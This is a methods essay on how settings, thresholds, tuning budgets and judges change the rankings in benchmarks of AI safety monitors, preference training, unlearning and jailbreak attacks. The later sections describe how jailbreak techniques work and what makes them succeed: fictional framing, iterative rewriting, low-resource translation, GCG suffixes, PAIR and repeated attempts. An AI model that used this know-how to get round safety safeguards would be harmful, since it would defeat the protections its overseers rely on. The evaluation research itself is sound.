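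Inherited settings can change the ranking of methods if they hurt some methods more than others. Suppose that with good settings, monitor A would have an AUC of 0.78 and monitor B would have 0.80. If inherited settings lower both AUCs by 0.03, B still leads. If they lower A's by 0.01 and B's by 0.04, A leads by 0.77 to 0.76. The ranking reverses only when B's AUC falls more than A's by over 0.02, the gap between them with good settings.

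Averaging over many datasets will even out these differences if the misfit varies randomly from one dataset to the next, but some monitors have more settings to get wrong. Average entropy has no hyperparameter that affects its AUC, whereas the quantitative method needs a layer, a choice of token and a number of clusters. Bad inherited settings can therefore lower the AUC of the quantitative method but not that of average entropy. The monitors that use token probabilities often had the best AUCs in the benchmark, which could be because they are better or because they had few settings to get wrong.

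Still, a method that needs no tuning has a real advantage. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* points out that an optimizer with good enough results on a small tuning budget (the number of settings tried before reporting a result) may be attractive even if another does better after a long search. This seems right, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that average entropy is better without tuning, not that it is better in general.

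Every benchmark ranks configurations, even when the team tunes carefully. Tuning replaces an inherited configuration with the best one found in a particular search, so the ranking depends on that search. The fact that a benchmark ranks configurations therefore doesn't prove that a team must tune, but a team that draws conclusions about methods has to report how it chose the settings.

### Thresholds in the benchmark of eight monitors

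We can use the published metrics to work out how often a monitor raised alerts. With LLaMA on NQ-OPEN, the box-based monitor has a safety gain (SG) of 0.24 and a residual hazard (RH) of 0.01. These add up to 0.25, so 25% of the outputs were unsafe, and the monitor flagged 0.24/0.25, or 96%, of them.

Its availability cost (AC) is 1.39. Under the explanation in the appendix, which fits the Random monitor's results better than the printed equation, each false alarm costs 2 and each correct alert earns 0.2. If false alarms are a share x of all outputs, then

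2x − 0.2 × 0.24 = 1.39

and x is 0.72. Since 75% of the outputs were safe, the monitor also raised alerts on about 96% of the safe outputs. The same calculation for all four models gives the last two columns of this table.

| Model | SG | RH | AC | Alerts on unsafe outputs | Alerts on safe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.24 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 96% | 96% |
| LLaMA2 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 1.53 | 100% | 97% |
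| Alpaca | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 91% | 98% |
| Vicuna | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 18% | 24% |

The printed equation would give 36% instead of 24% for the safe outputs with Vicuna, and nearly the same figures for the other models.

With LLaMA, a monitor that always raised an alert would have a safety gain of 0.25, a residual hazard of 0 and an availability cost of 1.45. The box-based monitor's results are almost the same. Yet Xie and colleagues take the high safety gains on the first three models as a sign that the method "accurately captures the pattern of the safe execution", and they recommend it for language tasks when safety is vital. Neither conclusion follows from these results, because a monitor that flagged every answer would do even better on safety gain and residual hazard while making the model unusable.

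With Vicuna, the monitor missed most of the unsafe outputs and flagged safe outputs slightly more often than unsafe ones. At the thresholds used, it hardly separated safe from unsafe outputs on any of the four models, and the main difference between models was how often it raised an alert. A reader who looked only at safety gain would wrongly conclude that the method works well on three models and badly on the fourth.

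Xie and colleagues also report AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. The box-based monitor's AUC was 0.70 with LLaMA and 0.74 with Vicuna, so it might do reasonably well at other thresholds. But some of the AUCs are hard to reconcile with the other metrics. For example, with LLaMA on NQ-OPEN, the quantitative method has a safety gain of 0.16, a residual hazard of 0.10 and an availability cost of 0.84. These values imply a recall of about 0.62 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.59.

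Recall can only rise as the threshold falls, so it is at most 0.62 while the false-alarm rate is below 0.59, and at most 1 after that. The area under the curve (AUC) is therefore at most 0.59 × 0.62 + 0.41 × 1, or about 0.78, and at most 0.79 after allowing for rounding in the published figures. The reported AUC is 0.80, most likely because it was computed from different outputs or different scores than the other metrics. This would fit the earlier suspicion that the team computed AUC on a subset of about 100 outputs. If so, the AUCs are weak evidence of what a better threshold would have achieved on the rest.

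The appendix refers readers to the project website for the thresholds and does not explain how the team chose them. Since the thresholds vary by model and task, the team can hardly have copied them all from papers about other models. The team may have tuned some of them for safety gain, which would lead to a monitor that flags nearly everything, since such a monitor maximises safety gain.

### A reversal at a common false-alarm rate

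The choice of threshold can also determine which of two monitors ranks higher. Suppose monitors A and B score the same 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are unsafe.

| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, inherited threshold | 0.90 | 0.40 | 180 | 320 | 0.18 |
| B, inherited threshold | 0.70 | 0.10 | 140 | 80 | 0.14 |
| A, stricter threshold | 0.55 | 0.10 | 110 | 80 | 0.11 |

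At the inherited thresholds, A has a higher safety gain than B (0.18 versus 0.14) but raises four times as many false alarms. If we change only the score at which A raises an alert, increasing it until both monitors have a false-alarm rate of 0.10, B has the higher safety gain (0.14 versus 0.11).

This does not show that B is better in general. If lowering B's threshold to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.40 gave it a recall of only 0.85, A would still lead at that rate, by 0.18 to 0.17. The choice would then depend on how many false alarms the user can accept. A user who sends alerts to a cheap automatic check might prefer A, while one who pays people to read every alert would probably prefer B.

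### Unequal tuning

A paper that introduces a new method often compares it with baselines that reuse settings from earlier work. The new method has usually been tuned more, and this alone can make it score higher. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's scores across settings are normally distributed with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.03. If the team runs the baseline once but reports the new method's best score from several settings, the new method will usually appear better.

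| Settings tried for the newcomer | Average best score | Chance of beating the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.735 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.756 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.775 | 99% |

The last column follows from counting. With 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, there are 21 scores from the same distribution, so the baseline has a one in 21 chance of having the highest. If the baseline gets five settings, the new method wins 20 times out of 25, or 80%. Each method has a 50% chance only when both get the same number of settings.

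The calculation treats the baseline's setting as a random draw, which may underestimate inherited settings. The baseline's inventors presumably chose values that worked well on their own model, and some of that benefit may carry over to a new model. But the new method's inventors also know their method well and are unlikely to pick settings at random.

How to interpret the 0.756 depends on why the scores vary. If some settings are better than others, the tuned new method does outperform the untuned baseline, but only because it was tuned. If the scores differ only by luck on the test outputs, the winning setting is no better than the rest and will average 0.70 on new data. If half of the variance comes from real differences between settings, it will average 0.728. A team should therefore choose settings on separate validation data and use the test data only for the final score.

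Kim and colleagues did this in their comparison of repair techniques for neural networks. They split each test set into one part to guide the search and another for the final evaluation. They also gave every technique the same time budget, set at 10, 20 or 50 times the training time of the faulty model. Under these conditions, random search did about as well as HEBO and BOHB, two advanced tuning algorithms that had beaten it in the papers that introduced them. With a budget of 20 times the training time, random search and HEBO both achieved a median of 55% of the improvement that the correct repair would have brought, and BOHB achieved 45%.

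Kim and colleagues suspect that the result differed from the earlier papers because of the size of the search, so the equal budgets may not be the reason. Their models had 15 hyperparameters on average, compared with six in the earlier studies. At the largest budget, HEBO did slightly better than random search. An equal budget makes a comparison fairer, but the result can still depend on the size of the budget and what the search covers.

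### How the choice of search can reverse a conclusion

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem with optimizers in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They repeated a well-known experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with SGD, Heavy Ball and Adam. SGD adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Heavy Ball does the same but keeps some of the momentum from previous steps, and Adam also rescales the step for each weight.

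When Cooper and colleagues searched a grid of learning rates and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, SGD and Heavy Ball were more accurate than Adam. When they also tuned ε, a constant that Adam adds to the denominator when rescaling a step, all three optimizers did about equally well. The error bars did not show that the ranking depended on the search, because they measured only the variation across five runs at each setting.

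The successful values of ε were between 10^10 and 10^12, so large that the constant swamps the rescaling and Adam behaves like Heavy Ball. Cooper and colleagues knew this before they ran the experiment and expected the result. The wide search arguably tested Heavy Ball under Adam's name, much as a single question to Alpaca appears in the monitor benchmark under the name SelfCheckGPT. But the original claim was about adaptive optimizers in general, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that a narrower claim about small values of ε might have held up.

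Their second example avoids this objection because only the learning rates changed. They trained a small language model with two optimizers that use momentum, Heavy Ball and Nesterov. Heavy Ball did better when they tried learning rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40, but Nesterov did better when they added 1, 5, 15, 25 and 35. Apart from random variation, adding learning rates should not have made either optimizer's best result worse, so Nesterov must have gained from one of the added values. A reader who saw only the shorter experiment could not have known this.

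To study the problem formally, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who has time t to run searches and shows the reader only the ones it likes. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if the demon can bring about at most one of two opposite conclusions. If it can lead the reader to conclude p, such as "A beats B", it must have no way of leading the reader to conclude the opposite. In their notation, this is

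¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

where ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within time t" and B means "the reader concludes". A cautious reader can meet this condition by accepting p only if an ordinary reader would accept it and no search within time t could have led the ordinary reader to accept ¬p.

Nobody can check every possible search, so Cooper and colleagues propose a practical version. The team tries K × R random settings, divides them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if

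R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

where γ limits how far the demon's way of sampling settings can differ from the team's. The required number of groups grows only with the square root of t, so ten times as many groups are enough against a demon with 100 times as much computing time.

The guarantee is much weaker against a demon that samples very differently from the team. With ten settings per group, raising γ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the required number of groups by about 90. The theorem also does not cover a demon that tries a hyperparameter value the team's search never includes. The method is useful against lucky draws within a reasonable search, but it can't be used to decide which hyperparameters to search.

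Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version on the image classifier, with 200 random settings per optimizer. They drew 11 results at a time, 10,000 times, and took the majority conclusion from each draw. In 78.8% of the draws, the conclusion was that SGD does not beat Adam, and in 83.2% it was that Heavy Ball does not beat Adam. Both conclusions meet a 75% agreement threshold, only the second meets 80%, and neither meets 90%. The team should therefore set the threshold before seeing the results.

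Their simpler advice is probably more useful for most benchmarks. Researchers should explain how they chose the search ranges, and widen each range until performance starts to get worse. For example, if the best layer for the box-based monitor is the last one tried, the team should try more layers if there are any. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats this advice and adds that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient, since others can reproduce the result of a misleading search.

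### Five ways to choose settings

The options below answer different questions, and each leaves some room for abuse.

| Option | Question it answers | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | How well does the published configuration work on new models and data? | Copying from whichever earlier paper suits a favoured method |
| Library defaults | What does a user get without changing anything? | Choosing a library or version whose defaults suit a favoured method |
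| Equal tuning budgets on separate validation data | Which method is best after a stated amount of tuning? | Searching near known good values for one method and over a huge range for another |
| Tuning by each method's authors | How well does each method work in expert hands? | Trying more settings than the rules allow, or tuning on the test data |
| Matched operating points | Which monitor catches the most unsafe outputs at the same false-alarm rate? | Choosing the false-alarm rate after seeing the results |

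Original settings are most useful as a control. If a method does much worse than its inventors reported, running it with their settings on their data can show whether the code is at fault. Library defaults are a reasonable choice for a benchmark aimed at people who will not tune, but the library's developers may have picked them for speed or a quick demonstration. The benchmark should state the library version, because defaults can change with an update.

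To give methods equal tuning budgets, researchers must choose between equal numbers of settings and equal computing time. Equal numbers of settings favour methods that take a long time per setting, while equal computing time favours fast ones. Kim and colleagues chose equal time, which was awkward for AutoTrainer, a repair tool that stops when it no longer detects a problem. They had to run it repeatedly until the time was up, and it gained little from the larger budgets.

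The search range matters as much as the budget. Twenty random settings have a 64% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of the range, since 1 − 0.95^20 is 0.64. If someone widens the range until those good settings make up only 1% of it, the chance falls to 18%. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* notes that the distribution used to sample settings affects how well an optimizer does. Asking each method's inventors to propose a range before the search begins would make it harder to bias the comparison this way.

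Rankings can also change with the size of the tuning budget, so it is better to report results for more than one. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* used four budgets, from a single run to a large random search. *When to Use Which?* (2026) compares eight tuning algorithms on 22 configurable software systems under different budgets, with 30 runs of each experiment.

Having a method's authors tune it makes the best use of their knowledge and prevents complaints that the benchmark team used the method badly. But some authors will not reply, and others will have more time and hardware than their rivals. The benchmark team can reduce these problems by running the tuning jobs on its own computers, counting the settings tried, and keeping the test data private. The team has to tune any method whose authors do not take part, and mark it clearly in the results because it may be at a disadvantage.

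Matched operating points apply only to monitors and other methods with a threshold. To get a false-alarm rate of 10%, the team sorts the safe validation outputs by score and sets the threshold just above the lowest 90%. With 100 safe validation outputs, the false-alarm rate on the test data could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%, while 1,000 would narrow this to about 8% to 12%. The team should therefore report the false-alarm rate on the test data next to the recall.

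A monitor that only answers yes or no, like the adapted SelfCheckGPT, has a single operating point, so it cannot be matched in this way. The team can instead set the other monitors to its false-alarm rate. When comparing only the other monitors, the team should choose one or more rates in advance, based on how many false alarms a real user could handle.

For a benchmark of monitors, combining several of these options is probably best. The team would try the same number of settings for each monitor, varying its layer, prompt or number of clusters, and select among them on validation data by AUC or by recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Selecting by safety gain would favor monitors that flag everything. The team would then set all thresholds to the same false-alarm rate and add a row with each monitor's original settings where these exist. Because scoring saved outputs takes little compute,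 even a small team should be able to try 20 settings per monitor.

Unlearning and alignment training are harder to tune, because trying 20 settings for each of ten methods would take 200 training runs on every model. A team with enough compute for only three settings per method should still try three for every method, and the learning rate is probably the most useful hyperparameter to vary. If even that takes too much compute, reusing earlier settings is defensible, provided that the team names them in its conclusion.

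## Measured effects of settings on comparisons of safety methods

Researchers have rerun several comparisons of safety methods with different settings. This changed the scores, and in some comparisons it also changed the ranking of the methods. The clearest cases come from alignment training, unlearning and jailbreak attacks. Attacks are included because benchmarks use them to test defences, so an attack's settings are also settings of the benchmark.

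### Adversarial training in 2020

The problem showed up early in image classification. By 2020 there were many variants of adversarial training, which attacks a classifier while training it, and their inventors claimed better robustness than the original. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reported that robustness on test images can peak and then decline during this kind of training, so training for too long makes a classifier less robust. The remedy is early stopping: measuring robustness on held-out validation images and keeping the version of the classifier that does best on them.

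Early stopping could account for the apparent advantage of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training reputed to be better than the ordinary method. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) gives an error under attack of 43.2% for ordinary adversarial training soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and 43.4% for TRADES, which also needed early stopping to reach its figure. The two methods are about level under the same stopping rule, but ordinary adversarial training looks worse if it alone runs to the end.

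Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, note that most of the proposed improvements to adversarial training helped less than stopping training early. They examined details that papers tend to overlook and that varied widely between methods, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. A slightly different weight decay could reduce accuracy under attack by more than 7%, which they think is probably enough to cancel the gain from a new method. When they trained earlier defences with a common set of settings, the defences did better than any published result.

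### Preference training after re-tuning

More recent work has run similar tests on language models. Much alignment training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from these pairs without a separate model of what people prefer. Later methods change DPO's formula, and their inventors have often claimed that the new versions work better.

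In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) re-tuned DPO and seven alternatives under the same training procedure. They measured the quality of summaries, answers and mathematics, so their results apply to safety only indirectly.

The eight methods are either pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise method compares the two answers with each other, and a pointwise method pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down separately. Two of the rivals, ORPO and ASFT, show the difference most simply. Training tries to make these quantities small:

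ORPO (pairwise): −log σ(β × r₁ − β × r₂)

ASFT (pointwise): −log σ(β × r₁) − log σ(−β × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores that the model gives the preferred and the rejected answer, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a hyperparameter. If r₁ is 5, r₂ is 3 and β is 1, the ORPO quantity is 0.13, because the preferred answer already has the higher score. The ASFT quantity is 3.06, because the rejected answer's score is still well above zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise methods use part of a model's capacity on pairs like this one, which the model already ranks correctly.

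The published versions of ORPO and ASFT have no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, tuning raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 percentage points, to 90.2%, and ASFT's by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. At β = 1 the win rates must therefore have been about 83% and 44%, so tuning cut ORPO's lead from 39 points to 3. With 500 summaries, a 3-point lead could easily be chance. ASFT's best β was 0.001, fifty times smaller than the lowest value in the main grid, so a search limited to that grid would have underestimated ASFT.

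A change to the training procedure affected ORPO's ranking even more clearly. ORPO and ASFT normally train a model to imitate good answers and to learn from preferences in a single step. Gorbatovski and colleagues split this into two steps and removed the imitation term from the second. They then measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, correcting for length.

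| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Settings listed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, one step, as published | 24 | 14.8% |
| ORPO, two steps | 3 | 24.1% |
| ASFT, one step, as published | 24 | 14.5% |
| ASFT, two steps | 3 | 16.4% |
| DPO, two steps | Not stated | 23.4% |

With its published procedure, ORPO trails DPO by almost 9 points even after a search over 24 settings. When training is split into two steps, it matches DPO with a search over three settings. More tuning of the published version would probably not have closed the gap, because the search did not include the two-step procedure. Separating the steps was not enough on its own. When ORPO started from a model that had finished the imitation step but still kept the imitation term, its win rate was 13.4%.

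ORPO was originally designed to learn in a single step, so a version with a separate imitation step is arguably no longer ORPO. A benchmark should therefore conclude that ORPO with a separate imitation step matched DPO in this experiment, because whether "ORPO matches DPO" is true depends on which version the reader has in mind.

Gorbatovski and colleagues then compared all eight methods, each at its best settings. They conclude that the reported advantages over DPO often disappear. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods had win rates between 19.0% (DPO) and 21.5% (SimPO) on ArenaHard, another benchmark scored by a judge model. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way and overlap, so SimPO's lead over DPO is uncertain. On a 3B model, no method was consistently best.

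For the 8B model, the tuning grids in the appendix list 7 settings for SimPO, 18 for DPO and 36 for NCA, a pointwise method. Gorbatovski and colleagues seem to have chosen the settings using one of the benchmarks they report, which tends to favour methods with more settings to try. SimPO still had the highest ArenaHard score and NCA one of the lowest, so the unequal numbers of settings cannot explain SimPO's lead over NCA.

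The best settings did not always transfer between models and tasks. ORPO's best β for following instructions was 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 on Mistral 7B, close enough that using one model's value for the other might have done little harm. For mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, the best β was 0.001, which is 1/500 of the Llama value.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the amount of data in the imitation step. With only 3% of the usual data, ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO but stayed behind DPO and IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues reused each method's best settings from the full-data runs, so ORPO and SimPO may have been further from their best settings than ASFT was. This makes it hard to tell whether ASFT copes better with little data.

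### Unlearning under two scoring rules

For unlearning, the most informative comparison keeps the trained models fixed and changes how the benchmark adds up their scores. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that had learned facts about fictitious authors and had to forget some of them. Each method was allotted 27 tuning trials because tuning can greatly improve even simple baselines, though the grids listed in the paper contain between 20 and 27 combinations.

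Each model has scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. Utility is how well the model still does everything else. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the unwanted data, using attacks that guess whether a text was in the training set. The last two columns are harmonic means, which are low if any component is low.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
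|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Excluding the privacy score moves GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. Using an ordinary average of all three scores would also raise GradDiff, to second place at 0.59, but SimNPO would stay first at 0.65.

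GradDiff ranked last partly because of how its settings were chosen. Measuring privacy requires a model that never saw the unwanted data, which a developer who needs unlearning does not have. Dorna and colleagues therefore chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, then ranked the chosen models with privacy included. For GradDiff, this selection rule meant searching for settings that erase as much as possible, and a milder setting might have ranked higher on the three-part score. Giving every method the same number of trials does not prevent this problem, because settings are still chosen by a different score from the one used in the final ranking.

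The ranking without privacy is flawed because it puts GradDiff first, at 0.87, far above the ideal result of unlearning, which is a model trained from the start without the unwanted data. That model scores 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility, for a harmonic mean of 0.47 (the published table gives 0.58, which is the model's three-part score). The ranking with privacy is clearly better for private data, where an outsider must not be able to tell what the model had learned before unlearning. But someone who wants to remove knowledge about weapons may not mind excessive forgetting, as long as utility stays high.

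### The number of attempts an attack gets

The largest reversal appears in an October 2026 experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight jailbreak attacks on three small open models using 50 harmful requests. An attack's success rate was the share of requests for which it obtained at least one answer that a judge accepted as harmful.

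They then changed the settings of two attacks on the model Vicuna. DeepInception puts the request inside a fictional story. The rewriting attack rephrases the request over several rounds and can run several of these searches from different starting points.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers allowed at first | 1 | Up to 25 |
| Success rate | 32% | 64% |
| Answers allowed after the change | 5 | Up to 5 |
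| Success rate | 66% | 16% |

The rewriting attack led by 32 points before the change and trailed by 50 afterwards. If each request is treated as an independent trial, these gaps are about 3.4 and 5.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs. The experiment can't show that the number of answers alone caused the reversal, because cutting the rewriting attack from five searches to one also reduced its starting points.

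More attempts help because each is another chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt had a 32% chance of success on every request, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 85% of requests. DeepInception reached 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

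Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 the plain requests, without any attack. The success rate was 0% with one answer per request and 50% with 100 answers per request at an ordinary temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are). The best of the eight attacks on Llama 2 had reached 30% with one answer per request. A ranking that ignored the number of attempts would therefore place the plain requests above all eight attacks.

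Some of the 50% may come from errors by the judge, which also accumulate over attempts. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful would make at least one such error in 100 harmless answers for 63% of requests, if its errors were independent. After informally reading the answers, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the true figure at about 42%, which is still above 30%.

The number of attempts could reverse a comparison of defences in the same way. Suppose that with defence A, the model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request, while with defence B, it always gives a harmful answer to 10% of requests and never to the rest. With one attempt per request, A fails on 2% of requests and B on 10%. With 100 attempts, A gives at least one harmful answer to 87% of requests, while B still fails on 10%. Which defence is better therefore depends on whether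 an attacker can repeat requests many times.

### Templates, precision and answer length

Details of the set-up can change an attack's success rate even when the attack, model and number of steps stay the same. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, against Llama 3.1 8B. They changed only details on which careful researchers might differ.

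| Change from the first row | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None: Meta's chat template, strict token filter | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Token filter from the nanoGCG package | 78% |
| Filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| Model weights stored at lower precision (int8) | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Switching to nanoGCG's filter made almost no difference, but the system message made a very large one. The smaller differences could be noise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a success rate of 50% on 150 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%, and many datasets in this field have only 100 to 500 prompts.

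This experiment tested only one attack on one model, so it cannot show whether settings change how methods rank. It does show how large a difference between two papers' results must be to mean much. If one paper reports 83% for a new attack and an earlier paper reports 75% for GCG, the 8-point difference is no larger than the difference between two chat templates. The same applies to comparisons of two defences that different teams tested with GCG.

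Beyer and colleagues point out that *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark with 510 harmful behaviours, provided early evidence that the length of the answer also affects measured attack success. There is still no standard length. Some researchers have the model generate a fixed number of tokens, while others limit the number that the judge reads.

A short limit on answer length may lead a judge to count a success that the full answer would not support, because a model may begin to comply and then stop complying. The judge may also miss a success when an attack asks for a story, since the harmful part may come late. A limit that suits one attack could therefore penalise another. Beyer and colleagues prefer to let the model finish its answer, since a user would normally see the full answer.

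Default settings can also distort comparisons of how much compute attacks need. GCG with its usual settings needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) per request, while PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes prompts for another, needs at most about 60,000 by Beyer and colleagues' estimate. But they found that GCG reaches substantial success rates with far fewer steps, so papers that run it only at its defaults overstate the compute it needs.

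The choice of attack also affects comparisons of defences. R2D2, a defence that trains a model against GCG, holds up fairly well against other attacks that try to force the same opening words. PAIR does not depend heavily on those words and can still break it. A benchmark that tested R2D2 only with attacks that try to force those words would rank it too high.

### Success rates from different papers

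*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together allow a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. In the paper's medical example, a trial of any size cannot show that a new treatment is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one. The second condition, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure the quantity it stands for.

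To apply the conditions, a researcher must define an ideal measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for three things: a rule for deciding which answers are harmful, a population from which the test requests are drawn, and the circumstances of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. The reported success rate estimates the chance of success under those choices. If two papers make different choices, their success rates estimate different quantities, and a significance test can only show that those quantities differ.

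The original comparison of DeepInception and rewriting is not conceptually coherent by this standard, because one rate is the chance of success with a single answer and the other is the chance with up to 25. This is like comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one. Setting the same limit on answers for both methods makes the rates more comparable, though rewriting still uses extra model calls to produce and check its prompts.

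Nguyen and colleagues also give a good example of poor validity. One of their attacks translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answers back. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0% over the three models, the highest of the eight attacks. A language model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but were no help.

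Across all eight attacks, the rank correlation between the two judges is about −0.45, so attacks that did well under one judge tended to do badly under the other. The stricter judge is more believable, at least for the translation attack, because someone read the answers. For most of the other attacks, nobody has checked enough answers to say which judge is more accurate.

Some changes of setting barely affect the usual success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for one attempt stayed mostly the same except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts became much more varied. Two papers that used different temperatures could therefore report similar success rates for one attempt but very different rates for fifty, for the same reason that the ranking of defences A and B reversed.

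### Orders that held

Nguyen and colleagues' data also contain an order that survived a change of judge. Averaged over the eight attacks, the three models have these success rates:

| Judge | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 87% | 74% | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 28% | 18% | 15% |
| Language model | 47% | 23% | 10% |

A model's attack success rate differs by a factor of up to about 4.5 depending on the judge, yet Vicuna is the easiest model to attack and Llama 2 the hardest under every judge. The ranking of the attacks varies much more between judges, probably because each attack produces its own style of answer, which a particular judge may score more or less leniently, while each model's average covers all eight styles. If so, averages over many attacks are more reliable for ranking models or defences than a test with one attack, but three models are too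 few to establish this.

In preference training, pairwise methods still outperformed pointwise ones after tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method had a higher average over its three best settings than every pointwise method, so the result does not depend on a single favorable setting. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise methods gave the largest gap on every metric (p = 0.014). The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B, and on Qwen2.5-14B in mathematics.

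With 3B models and with Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise methods did about as well as the other group, or the results were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues think the difference between the groups matters only when a task is moderately difficult for the model. The conclusion that pairwise methods are better or about equal would be right in nearly all of their tests, while the conclusion that ORPO is the best method would often be wrong. Conclusions about broad groups seem to hold across settings better than conclusions about single methods, probably because one badly tuned method has less influence on a group's results.

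Some settings had little effect on quality. Models that received about 10% of the data in the imitation step reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it. A team with little computing power could reasonably use less data in that step and use the saved compute to tune β and the learning rate. Using less than 5% of the data calls for more care, because ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO in that range.

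Most of the gaps between well-tuned methods in these studies were small, and a developer who has to choose between two defences this month needs that particular ranking to be right. Beyer and colleagues give the best argument for worrying less about flawed benchmarks. A small, imperfect test can still detect a large effect, and one team has demonstrated very strong attacks with only 50 requests. Machine learning has also progressed rapidly with flawed metrics, for example in image generation. Both points are true, but the first applies only to large effects, and the second concerns a field's progress over several years, which does not require every ranking to be right.

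### Changes in score and changes in order

| Source | What changed | Change in score | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* | When adversarial training stops | 43.2% error with early stopping, rising later | About level with TRADES |
| Pang and colleagues | Weight decay | Over 7% of accuracy under attack | Possible, but no specific swap given |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | β, for summaries | ORPO +7.0 points, ASFT +43.4 | None: ORPO's lead falls from 39 points to 3 |
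| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Separate imitation step | ORPO +9.3 points | ORPO goes from well behind DPO to level |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 3% of the imitation data | Lower for all methods | ASFT overtakes ORPO and SimPO |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Average of three best settings instead of the single best | Not compared here | None: pairwise methods stay ahead on the 8B model |
| Dorna and colleagues | Privacy left out of the total | GradDiff from 0.009 to 0.87 | GradDiff goes from last to first |
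| Nguyen and colleagues | Attempts and searches | DeepInception +34 points, rewriting −48 | Reversed |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Judge, when ranking attacks | Translation from 96.0% to 2.7% | Translation goes from first to last |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Judge, when ranking models | Llama 2 from 45% to 10% | None |
| Beyer and colleagues | Template, filter, precision | 71% to 85% | Not tested: one attack, one model |
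| Beyer and colleagues | System message removed | 77% to 47% | Not tested: one attack, one model |

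## Testing and reporting how far a ranking depends on its settings

Researchers found the reversals in the previous section by rerunning comparisons with other settings. A benchmark team can do the same before it publishes. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. It measures how much the ranking depends on the configuration the team used, whereas tuning is a search for each method's best configuration.

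### Choosing what to vary

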